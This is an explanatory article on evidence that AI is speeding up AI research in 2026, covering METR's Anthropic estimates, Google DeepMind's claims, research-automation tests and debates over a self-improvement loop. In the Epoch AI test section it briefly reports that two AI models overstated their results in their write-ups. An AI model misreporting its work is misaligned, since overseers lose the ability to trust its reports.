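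If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two, according to Cotra's (2026) calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both training compute and software. Compute growth didn't speed up, so software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and computing power matter equally for software research, labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or 4- to 9-fold.

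Even that isn't enough to keep up the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put the figure as high as 12, but METR gave these estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought.

### A later arrival of reasoning models?

Anthropic may simply have caught up with a change that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speedups, and coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's.

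This would also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR gives two other possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The reinforcement-learning explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI contributed at first, but not its judgement that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up. The evidence for that judgement is redacted.

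Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, makes the data harder to interpret because it scored so far above earlier models that part of the acceleration looks like a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more computing power for it than the trend predicts. If so, progress could return to a slower pace with later models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but dprkay thinks a one-time increase might still be possible.

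When dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the line after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. Mowshowitz adds that the case for a jump alone depends on leaving out unreleased models, which continue the faster trend. So progress probably sped up lastingly as well as jumping, but the speedup may be less than a doubling. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted also mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor.

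### Google's steady rate

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab's new model, covered in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment.

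In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized AI's help in building its successors, calling it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that he also credited this help for the faster pace of new releases.

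Both accounts could be true. If research keeps getting harder, a lab needs more effort every year to improve at the same rate, and AI may now supply much of that extra effort. AI would then be a major cause of progress without speeding it up. Alternatively, the lab may have sped up since October. An interview without new measurements can't show which explanation is right, and a company chief has reasons to describe recent gains favourably.

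### Can models do the important parts of research?

Two tests from October 2026 gave very different impressions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

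In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

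If models choose experiments well, each experiment yields more, so the loop can be stronger when chips are scarce. But choosing experiments for a given task is different from inventing a new method. The two tests also covered only eight tasks and one training method, a small sample of AI research, so neither can show how much of that research AI could take over.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks does not automate progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of researchers' work instantly and people had to do the rest at the old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If the remaining 10% must wait for experiments to finish, better AI can't remove that limit.

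The companies' own figures give some support to Narayanan's view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR estimates that overall progress rose about twofold. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code while progress continued at its usual rate.

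The argument is weaker as a prediction, because the tasks that people still do can change. A year ago, many would have said that choosing experiments was one of them. If AI eventually does every research task, the remaining limits will be computing power and time, and the second number in the product reflects how much they slow the loop. Narayanan's point is a good reason not to measure acceleration by the amount of code AI writes, but it doesn't limit how much AI could contribute.

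### How strong is the loop?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If so, each gain in AI's ability currently leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large. These further gains shrink with each round, adding a total of 11% to 25% to the original improvement. Naam expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies, but sees sharp diminishing returns and argues that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace.

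Naam published this in September, less than six weeks before METR's assessment, and based it partly on the lack of any sign of acceleration. That premise now looks wrong for Anthropic. Naam's main claim could still be right, because AI can raise the pace of progress without the loop being strong enough to keep raising it. Naam also used data from OpenAI, where the loop may be weaker than at Anthropic, and called for better data.

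*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's findings. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. Davidson considers the evidence for this strong, because AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, and on this he has changed his mind only moderately.

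His reasoning follows the three links of the loop. METR's findings suggest that a moderate rise in ability recently led to a large rise in research labour, so the link from ability to labour is much stronger than he had thought. The link from labour to total research effort also looks stronger, because progress roughly doubled even though computing power grew no faster than before. Some economists believe that the scarcest input limits the speed of progress, in which case the extra labour should have made little difference.

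Chips could still become a tighter constraint later, and Davidson considers this the most plausible version of the argument. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

Davidson thinks the link from research effort to better AI is only slightly stronger than he had believed. Part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier without extra effort. If AI's labour accounts for less of the acceleration, this link must account for more. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion still may or may not happen. Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

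Davidson keeps the two conclusions separate, which is more convincing than either a confident prediction of an explosion or Naam's seemingly confident multiple. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved while the company's computing power was still growing quickly, so METR's findings can't directly show what would happen if the number of chips stopped rising.

### A lasting acceleration or a one-off jump

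A one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only for a while. Suppose research effort has long grown by 50% a year, and AI suddenly multiplies researchers' labour by ten. If labour and computing power matter equally, total effort roughly triples. Suppose AI's contribution then stops rising, so effort returns to growing by 50% a year. The speed-up in software progress fades as follows, whatever the value of r.

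| Time after the rise | Speed of software progress, relative to before |
|---|---|
| At once | 3 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 1.2 times |

If AI's contribution rises and then levels off, the software stays permanently ahead of its old path but ends up growing at the old rate. A lasting acceleration requires AI's contribution to keep growing. One year of fast progress at Anthropic isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, especially because AI's contribution rose over several months rather than all at once.

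By late 2027 it should be clearer which kind of growth is happening. If the AECI's slope falls back towards its old value while training compute keeps growing as before, the acceleration was a one-off. If the AECI keeps rising in a straight line at the new slope, capability is still growing exponentially but with a shorter doubling time. Hyperbolic growth would bend the line upward, as each generation of AI shortened the time to the next.

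OpenAI's progress provides a second test. It already sped up in 2024 because of reasoning models, so if AI's labour is now the main cause of faster progress, it should speed up again as OpenAI's agents do more of the company's research. If it doesn't, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes more likely.

The most direct test would be an experiment in which a company gives AI agents a fixed number of chips and a research problem, varies how much work the agents do, and measures how much the software improves with each doubling of that work. This would measure the last two links of the loop together, without the need to separate the effects of people, chips and AI in historical data. To learn whether ideas run out, the company would have to continue through several doublings of the software, starting each round from the improvements made in the last.
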